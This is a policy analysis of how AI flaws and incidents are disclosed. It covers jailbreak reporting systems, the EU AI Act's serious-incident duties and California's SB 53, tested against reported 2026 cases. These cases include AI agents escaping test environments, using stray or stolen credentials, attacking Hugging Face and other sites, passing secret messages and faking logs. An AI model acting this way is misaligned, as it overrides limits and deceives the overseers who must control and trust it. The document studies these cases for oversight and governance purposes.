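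Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel to settle disputes between finder and developer. A developer is now often the only party that can check a claim about its model, and a finder whom it turns away can only go public. The panel could look at the developer's confidential data and decide without a public fight. The proposal would also automate part of the checking. Each report would include the inputs that trigger the flaw, and software would run them on the model and rerun them periodically to see whether later versions had the same problem.

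The weak point of the process described by Cattell and colleagues is its reliance on the model card. A company can be held to very little if its card makes few promises, and Cattell and colleagues describe the card for Mistral's base model as too sparse for their process. The automatic check may be the more useful part for warning other companies, because the same inputs could be run on their models too.

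The second proposal deals more directly with warnings. Shayne Longpre of MIT and 33 co-authors set it out in a 2025 paper, which Longpre and Appel summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. One of its three parts is a standard report form, on which finders would identify the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw, name the policy it violates and, where relevant, give the rate at which the bad output appears. Another is a safe harbour that developers would give good-faith researchers. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), this would protect them from punitive account bans as well as lawsuits. Protection from bans matters because a researcher without an account may be unable to test the model.

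The third part is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would receive the reports, send them to every developer, app maker or agency that needs them, set an embargo and consider requests to extend it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests letting recipients subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would automatically receive any report tagged "Llama 3.3". Tags would work well for models the finder had tested but would miss vulnerable models that nobody had tested, so the center would also need to run its own tests or warn developers without knowing whether their models were affected.

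The case for a center depends partly on what finders do without one. Longpre said in a talk on the proposal, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, that finders tend to keep quiet because they don't know where to report, email a single company, or post the flaw on social media so that nobody else gets the credit. He gave no figures. The later survey of 12 systems gives his account some support. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from seven fields to 53. Only two asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, which a developer needs to know to decide how urgently to act.

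### One jailbreak and three developers

For example, a university researcher might find a prompt that gets models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer detailed questions about dangerous pathogens.

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has to report it to each company separately. OpenAI's security and safety bounties exclude jailbreaks, so she can fill in a feedback form for no reward, or apply to the bio bounty and sign a non-disclosure agreement. At Anthropic, she can write to an email address or apply to the model safety bounty. Google excluded jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme when Piao and colleagues checked, and it sends problems with content to a different channel. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day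 or more. Notifying three would take less time, so a determined researcher could manage it.

The confidentiality terms could cause more trouble. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants may not disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent. Read literally, this would prevent the researcher from telling OpenAI and Google if she joins the programme and reports there first. Anthropic assures researchers in its public bounty policy that they are free to report similar flaws to other organisations, but the model safety bounty has its own agreement, and its published terms contain no such assurance. Anthropic might well consent if she asked, but using the best-paid route at one developer could still delay the warning to the other two.

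Even if she tells all three, each company triages the report separately and sets its own publication date. If Anthropic finishes first and lets her publish, readers may learn a technique that still works on the other two companies' models.

Under the proposed arrangements, the researcher would file one report. Longpre and colleagues have built a system for this, also called FLARE-AI, with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The finder first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The system refuses reports involving such material and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because merely possessing the evidence can be a crime. The researcher's report passes this check, so she continues to the form, where she must fill in six fields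 and can fill in up to 30. She includes her prompts and the number of times each one worked.

The system suggests where to send the report based on the models she names, and she chooses the three developers and the CERT Coordination Center. All three developers would then hear about the flaw at about the same time, regardless of which one she thought of first. The coordinator could confirm the flaw, agree on a common embargo and contact developers whose models she hadn't tested. She could publish once the embargo ended.

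Most of the system needed for coordinated disclosure does not exist yet. Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. At release, it could produce a report for anyone but deliver it to only a few organisations. A person or institution still has to arrange the embargo, because FLARE-AI only distributes reports. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* leaves the embargo to whichever organisation receives the report. Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI speeds up fixes, and Longpre and colleagues list that question as future work.

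### Attackers, bad reports and failures behind closed doors

The most obvious danger of disclosure is that it helps attackers. In ordinary software, an embargo addresses this by delaying disclosure until users can install a fix. But an AI developer may never completely fix a jailbreak, and one company's fix doesn't protect other companies' models. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that early disclosure is riskier when a flaw carries over between models, and they propose that the center set a suitable delay for sensitive flaws.

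Permanent secrecy would be safer against attackers in the short run, but developers outside the agreement would learn nothing, and the finder would lose her one means of pressure on a company that ignores her. She could make publication less dangerous by describing the type of flaw, the models affected and the success rate without releasing the prompts. That would be enough to make other developers look for the problem, though it might also help a skilled attacker.

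A center that held reports of many unfixed flaws would be an attractive target for attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by keeping no central store of reports. A center that managed embargoes would find it harder to go without one, because it would need to know which flaws were still unfixed.

Developers also worry about the number of bad reports. Anthropic warns that it may close false or theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI systems, and it requires a working demonstration of each vulnerability. A finder can now use a chatbot to write a convincing but false report in minutes, while an engineer may need hours to show that it is wrong. If reports go to many recipients, one bad report could waste the time of a dozen teams.

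The best reply is to check each report once, before it goes out. Automatic tests like those Cattell and colleagues propose could reject any report whose prompts do not work. For dangerous biology, the tests could confirm that a model answered but might not establish that the answer was correct, which takes an expert. A center would therefore need specialist staff, and neither Longpre and Appel's proposal nor Cattell and colleagues' settles who would pay for them.

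Outsiders also see only part of what can go wrong, because they can test released models but have no access to unreleased models, internal logs or a company's test machines. Longpre describes outside testing as a complement to in-house work. For released models, its advantages come from the range of people who use them. He estimates that there are about a billion users, speaking many languages that no internal team speaks fluently, and a doctor or lawyer may notice an error that an engineer would miss.

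That reply does not help with failures during internal testing. When a model enters another organisation's systems during a test, even that organisation may not notice, as in Anthropic's case. The developer's employees may know, but a disclosure programme for outside researchers is not designed for them. Unless an employee speaks up or an affected organisation notices, other developers will hear of the failure only if the developer responsible reports it, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

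## The case for compulsory reports, and the EU's rules

When reporting is voluntary, companies share what suits them. Supporters of compulsory reporting want the law to cover the failures that companies would rather keep to themselves.

Two cases from 2026 support compulsory reporting. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such events, although California's SB 53 covers some of the most serious. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional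 Oversight*, Branch (2026) objects that developers largely decide for themselves how to disclose incidents, and calls for Congress to set enforceable standards.

Unlike a rival company, an authority can demand documents or order a repair, but only if it hears of the failure. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said that her officials had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, a problem that a duty to report cannot solve.

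A general duty to report also puts honest companies at less of a disadvantage. When every company has to report, customers have less reason to see a report as a sign of unusual carelessness, and a company that keeps quiet risks a fine.

The main argument against compulsory reporting is that it could lead companies to disclose less. Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's business school makes this argument in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026). His worst case is a company that hides a vulnerability because it expects a report to bring punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compares AI failures to product defects, which a manufacturer can sometimes detect when customers and regulators cannot. A regulator in that position depends on the company to tell it about the defect, which is a reason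 to require reports but also a reason not to punish companies for making them. A sensible law would therefore penalise a company more heavily for not reporting a failure than for the failure itself.

### Two duties in one law

The EU AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", who are roughly the frontier developers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which are used for sensitive tasks such as screening job applicants or supporting medical devices. If a recruitment company builds its product on a frontier model, it could have a duty under Article 73 while the model's developer has one under Article 55.

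| | General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-risk AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 55(1)(c) | Article 73 |
| Who receives the report | The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities where appropriate | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened |
| Deadline in the Act | "Without undue delay" | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
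| Position in December 2026 | In force since 2 August 2025 and enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Little or no practical effect until the high-risk rules apply |

The last row reflects amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, which moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for most systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission had earlier announced that Article 73 would apply from August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives the December 2027 date for a related duty, which requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. For now, Article 55 is the duty that matters to frontier developers.

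Developers have less official guidance on Article 55 than makers of high-risk systems have on Article 73. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on Article 73 with worked examples, but it expressly excluded the duty in Article 55. The law firm Freshfields also noted this exclusion.

Both duties depend on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49). It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to at least one of four results:

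- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" widens the definition considerably. A model that gives a hospital engineer bad instructions could cause a reportable incident even though the engineer carried them out, but only if one of the listed harms follows.

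### Deadlines under the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets specific deadlines. Independent experts prepared this voluntary code, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. The rules for serious incidents are in Commitment 9 of the safety and security chapter. The time allowed depends on the harm and runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

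| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

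A reasonable likelihood that the developer's model caused the harm is enough to require a report. Developers must report cyberattacks sooner than deaths, presumably because an attack may still be going on and a prompt report could help to stop it.

In the first report, the developer must give the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, and the evidence of the model's involvement. The developer must also state what it has done or plans to do, and any action it recommends to the authorities. It can add the analysis of root causes later, along with any connected patterns it has noticed in its monitoring. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution, and the developer must keep its records for at least five years.

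Signatories also have to look for incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), they must follow outside sources such as press reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report problems. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that companies have to start keeping records before anything goes wrong, because the early signs of an incident are scattered and short-lived, and a company may have overwritten them by the time it knows it needs them.

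On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the form's fields follow the information that Commitment 9 requires, and developers can use the form to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c). A common form should make reports from different companies easier to compare.

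A company that hasn't signed the Code still has the duty under Article 55, but it can choose another way to comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It could argue that three weeks was not an undue delay. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code.

### A near miss under the definition

The hypothetical agent that used a stray password to get into its developer's cloud account, but did no damage, is a useful test case.

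The escape easily counts as an incident or malfunction. According to the law firm Hunton, the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems gives unexpected behaviour as an example. But the agent hurt nobody and damaged nothing. The developer's cloud account isn't critical infrastructure, and it kept working throughout. If the account held no personal data, it is hard to see which fundamental right the escape could have affected. Article 3(49) therefore creates no duty to report it. The definition covers only harm that an incident leads to, not the great damage the agent might have gone on to do.

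The answer could be different if the account had held customers' personal records and the agent had read them. The developer might then have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. A duty to report may seldom arise this way, because most of the rogue attacks reported in 2026 exposed no personal data, according to Fischer and Presta.

The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the four harms in the Act do not include such breaches. The Commission's guidelines class them as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding. A developer could argue that a breach counts as a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four harms. Even if a court rejected that argument, a harmless intrusion into the developer's own account might not be "serious".

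Lawyers disagree about whether even much larger events must be reported. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, since it arguably caused none of the listed harms. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that this attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. When specialists disagree about an attack on another company's live systems, a developer can easily persuade itself that it need not report a less conspicuous escape.

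The Act also may not cover failures during testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Some experts therefore think it doesn't apply to the summer's escapes, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, however, a Commission official says that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that view, the password case stays exempt because the agent never got beyond its developer's systems.

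Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds that three of the Code's measures outside Commitment 9 do cover near misses. Developers have to consider near misses when they identify risks. After a near miss, they may also have to reassess their safety framework or update a Model Report, the document in which a developer explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. The AI Office could therefore learn of the stray password eventually, but only if the developer decided that the escape undermined its earlier assessment, and the 2-to-15-day deadlines would not apply.

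### The Forum's three objections

The Frontier Model Forum has warned that a badly designed reporting requirement can fail in three ways, though it has not opposed mandatory reporting itself.

The Frontier Model Forum's first concern is that vague reporting criteria will lead companies to interpret the duty differently, so nobody will be able to compare their reports. It wants definitions based on concrete thresholds or categories of harm. Article 3(49) lists categories of harm but does not define how serious a harm has to be. The law firm Latham & Watkins likewise noted that the Code left open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

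OpenAI's record suggests this concern is justified. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but did not report two other episodes. In one, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online library of software. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the library for harmless tasks.

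In the other episode, agents used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a noticeboard. EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports that four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which tried to exploit security flaws in the site. When the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, Hennis thought the report was about the wiki. Euractiv's later account, which separates the incidents, makes it more likely that the report was about Hugging Face.

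In Europe this vagueness seems to have led to too few reports, rather than the many trivial ones the Forum fears, because companies can interpret the threshold in their own favour. The Commission could reduce the problem by issuing worked examples for Article 55, as it has done in draft for Article 73.

Commitment 9 largely addresses the second objection, that short deadlines produce premature reports, because the first report doesn't have to include a root-cause analysis and the developer can state which facts it doesn't yet have. Waiting also has drawbacks. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI apologised after the Medicare breach and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Two days is still very little time to describe a chain of events, but that deadline applies only to serious and irreversible disruptions of critical infrastructure.

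Contrary to the last objection, sharing a failure does not itself create a duty to report under the EU's rules, at least for the sender. The duty depends on harm and on the developer being aware that its model was involved, so a company that tells the Frontier Model Forum about the stray password has no more to report to the AI Office than it did before.

The recipient's position is riskier. If the warning leads it to search its own logs and it discovers that one of its agents disrupted a power company in the spring, the two-day period would start from that discovery. A company that feared this could avoid looking, although a signatory that ignored warnings would be breaking its commitment to track incidents. A dated notice to rivals could also become evidence of when the sender knew about a failure, which might make the sender's lawyers cautious about sharing anything close to the threshold.

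### Fines, investigations and secrecy

The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine is for breaking the Act, so a company that doesn't sign the Code can still be fined. Giving the AI Office incorrect or misleading information can also lead to a fine, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If a company provides insufficient information, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, and the Commission can ultimately restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

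The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, and a whistleblower tool that employees can use to report failures that happen during internal tests.

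In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes. It found the information the companies had volunteered insufficient, Hardwareluxx reported. According to Uuk, the Commission wrote again on 6 November to ask how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission might already have had many of these basic facts if the reporting duty were clearer.

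In December a Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, though some accounts call these requests an investigation. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). They suggested that it might treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment during internal research, which could get around the exemption for testing. The Commission has not announced any fine.

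These proceedings will show how much protection an honest company gets. Signatories to the Code recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That wording still allows the Commission to penalise the underlying failure, and the law firm act legal doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. If OpenAI pays heavily for the attack it reported and nothing for the episodes it didn't report, other developers will draw Laseter's conclusion. The Commission could prevent this by giving credit for prompt reports and pursuing failures to report.

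Outsiders can see little of this process. Neither Article 55 nor Commitment 9 requires anyone to publish an incident report, and the Act's confidentiality rules cover what the AI Office receives. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but declined to say when, so outsiders cannot check whether it met the five-day deadline. It also did not publicly name the recipients of its August requests. Uuk summarises an open letter whose signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about themselves, because the strictest duties depend on those declarations.

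### Whether the AI Office can warn other developers

Article 55 does not require the AI Office to pass on what it learns. A rival developer whose model has the same weakness has no right under the Article to see the report, or even to learn that it exists.

The AI Office is probably allowed to issue a warning that leaves out confidential details. The Act protects trade secrets and other business information, but a notice that agents had used stray passwords to leave their test environments need not reveal either, or name the company. However, Article 55 does not expressly provide for such notices or set a procedure for them, and a cautious official might hesitate to send one while the Commission is considering action against the company that supplied the information.

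The AI Office could also warn developers by asking them questions. If it asked every frontier developer whether its test agents had ever used credentials that nobody gave them, each company would know what to look for. A developer could suggest such a question in its first report, which has room for recommendations to the authorities. The AI Office can evidently discuss incidents with outsiders in general terms. According to Uuk, in November 2026 it gave the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which includes business and civil society representatives, an overview of technical developments that covered incidents. But a periodic overview would usually come too late for a developer that is about to start the same test. None of these measures would help rivals in the password case, because the AI Office would probably never receive a report.

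## California's SB 53 and its first test

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The law's first test came that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Cal OES found that the attack fell below the threshold for a report.

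### What counts as a critical safety incident

The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Event | Must someone have died or been hurt? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them | Yes |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Not necessarily, because property damage above $1 billion is enough |
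| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Yes |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" and must happen outside a test designed to provoke it |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

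- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risk from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model.

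These thresholds are high. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers and cost it $200 million, but no patient was harmed, the developer would not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt or the stolen model caused a catastrophe. The law's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition that also includes weight theft leading to property damage.

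SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Every developer of such a model must report incidents, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes this as a duty of "large" developers. Some of the law's other duties apply only to large developers, defined as those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

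SB 53 is clearer than the EU Act about failures during testing. It has no general exemption for unreleased models, and developers must state in their incident reports whether the incident was associated with internal use. An escape from a test environment can therefore be reportable if it fits one of the law's four descriptions.

### Deadlines and recipients

A developer has 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it to Cal OES. The wording does not specify whether the period starts when the developer discovers the event or when it realises that the event qualifies. The difference matters most for deception, because an engineer might notice an odd log entry in March and only work out in May that an agent had forged it.

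If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. It must still report the incident to Cal OES within 15 days, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators just before the bill passed.

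The shorter deadline is narrower than it seems, because it applies only to a critical safety incident, which usually means that somebody has already been hurt. The committee's own example is a developer detecting that its model helped develop a bioweapon. A responsible company would call the police anyway, but the final definition, read literally, would not cover that discovery until the weapon had caused harm, unless the model had also deceived its developer.

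In its report, a developer must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, provide a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and say whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must send regular updates. Members of the public can also report incidents. According to the codified section reproduced by Counsel Stack, Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

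Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, whether or not an incident has occurred. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to Cal OES. The Assembly committee thought this especially important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release. Cal OES could learn from these summaries that a company is worried about agents getting round its monitoring, but the company does not have to list the near misses behind its assessments.

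### Who may see a report

California's public-records law does not apply to incident reports or to the summaries of internal risk, so a journalist or rival cannot obtain them by request. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. Few companies train models of this size, so if Cal OES reviewed only one or two incidents in a year, it might have to remove most of the useful detail to keep the companies anonymous.

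Cal OES and the state's Attorney General may pass individual reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Rival developers are not on this list. Before sharing a report, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. A rival might still learn of a reported failure from a federal agency that received the report, or recognise it in the annual report many months later.

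Cal OES is in some ways well placed to warn companies. It houses the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, through which public agencies, universities and private companies share information about cyber threats, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). SB 53 restricts who may receive incident reports but has no rule about general advice based on them. Cal OES could perhaps use the center to advise every developer to check its test machines for stray passwords, without naming the company that found the problem. But it has no duty to issue such advice, and might prefer not to if it is worried about trade secrets.

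### Penalties

A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less has the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty for failing to do so.

The maximum penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue just over $500 million, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The EU's maximum is at least 3% of turnover. A company that feared lawsuits or losing customers might find it cheaper to keep quiet and risk the penalty.

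A developer might also expect nobody to notice a violation. ARI, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither remark explains how Cal OES applied the definition, but most of the reasoning is easy to reconstruct.

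OpenAI lost control of its models, which escaped through an unknown software flaw and then used stolen credentials and outside computers to get into Hugging Face's live systems. But a loss of control is reportable only if it results in death or injury, and the detailed account in the Assembly committee's background paper mentions neither. The rule on model weights does not apply either. The agents might have reached some of the weights stored on Hugging Face, but that would be reportable only if the weights belonged to a frontier model and somebody was hurt as a result.

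The attack comes closer to the definition of catastrophic harm. The models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, so their conduct fits two of the three descriptions. But the scale does not fit, because the background paper gives no sign that the attack endangered dozens of lives or caused anywhere near $1 billion in damage.

The rule on deception is much harder to dismiss because it doesn't require any harm. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in an independent report that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking a log looks like an attempt to deceive whoever monitors the agent.

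OpenAI could argue that the agents were taking part in an evaluation. But the law excludes only deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and this one tested hacking, so the exclusion probably does not apply. The company could also argue that the agents faked the logs to get a better score and were not trying to subvert its monitoring. That argument depends on technical evidence about what the agents were doing.

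The third reply is the best. The deception must demonstrate a materially increased risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could argue that agents looking for test answers did not come close to causing one. But models that escape, attack a company for several days and falsify their records have shown much of what a far more damaging attack would require. The law does not define "materially increased", so a court could accept either argument. OpenAI therefore at least arguably had to report the attack.

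Snow may not have had this evidence, because he spoke on 10 August and METR published its findings later that month. Developers may also overlook the rule on deception, the only one that requires no harm. The Legislature's background paper for the hearing omits it, describing the duty as covering incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

The other break-ins were more clearly outside SB 53. Mission Local reports that the law did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or an earlier one in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Anthropic's models got out through a connection that should have been closed, so they had no need to deceive anyone. Neither did the agent described earlier that used a stray password and did no damage. Its developer would have no duty to report it in California and probably has none in the EU.

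OpenAI may still face legal consequences in California. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the attack. Under SB 53, he can also seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework or makes misleading statements about it, even if the developer had no incident to report.

### Why the law is so narrow

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had proposed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, SB 1047 would have required independent audits and safety measures before training began, including a way to shut the model down. The penalty for a first offence could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum would have been roughly $10 million or more.

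Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 does little to meet the last objection, since it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

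Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Senator Scott Wiener based SB 53 on some of them. The bill became narrower as it went through the Legislature. In July 2025, Wiener's office described the reportable incidents as including "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control". By September, lawmakers had limited some types of reportable incident to those that caused harm, a change the committee attributes to opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped the independent audits planned from 2030, and replaced public disclosure of internal risk assessments with confidential summaries. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the changes followed lobbying by the technology industry.

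The attack on Hugging Face was both a serious cyberattack and a loss of control, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it under a law that matched the description in the July press release. However, that description is not a legal definition.

There are reasonable arguments for the narrower version. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for basing its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. A duty that depends on injury or death is also easier to apply than one that depends on how bad an event might have been. It produces fewer trivial reports, and companies know more or less what they have to report.

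The main weakness of this argument is that near misses are evidence about risk. The committee hoped that incident reports would help identify potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". If a company has to report a loss of control only after someone has been hurt, the state learns of the danger too late for that. Lawmakers who want evidence before tightening the rules will also find it harder to get, because the current rules let companies keep most of it to themselves.

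Wiener now says that the critics who called his warnings science fiction were wrong. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack because it gave the state several ways to act. The committee's account of the bill partly supports him, since the bill's penalties also applied to theft, property damage and imminent risks to public safety, even if nobody died. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, argues that the bill would have led to mandatory audits and measures to prevent a loss of control. But auditors might not have found a software flaw that OpenAI's own staff had missed.

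Wiener was more positive about SB 53 before the attack. In February 2026, he said it would make a good national standard, though it was too soon to judge its effects, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also predicted that mandatory audits could return under the next governor. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the members of Congress who urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, told Mission Local they did not regret their position. Khanna wants federal regulation instead.

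Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is only partly true of incident reporting. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It doesn't have to review the definition of "critical safety incident", which is the one that mattered in July. Lawmakers can amend that definition at any time, but nobody has a regular duty to tell them when it needs changing.

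### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. That August, its global affairs chief wrote to Newsom asking that California treat compliance with federal and international safety frameworks as compliance with state law (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI argued that a patchwork of state rules would help Chinese companies, which were unlikely to obey them. It compared the danger to the effect of a 1970 environmental law that had made it much harder to build housing in California.

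The company got part of what it wanted. Under SB 53, Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's, and developers can then choose to follow the federal standards instead of the state's. The law has no such option for international frameworks.

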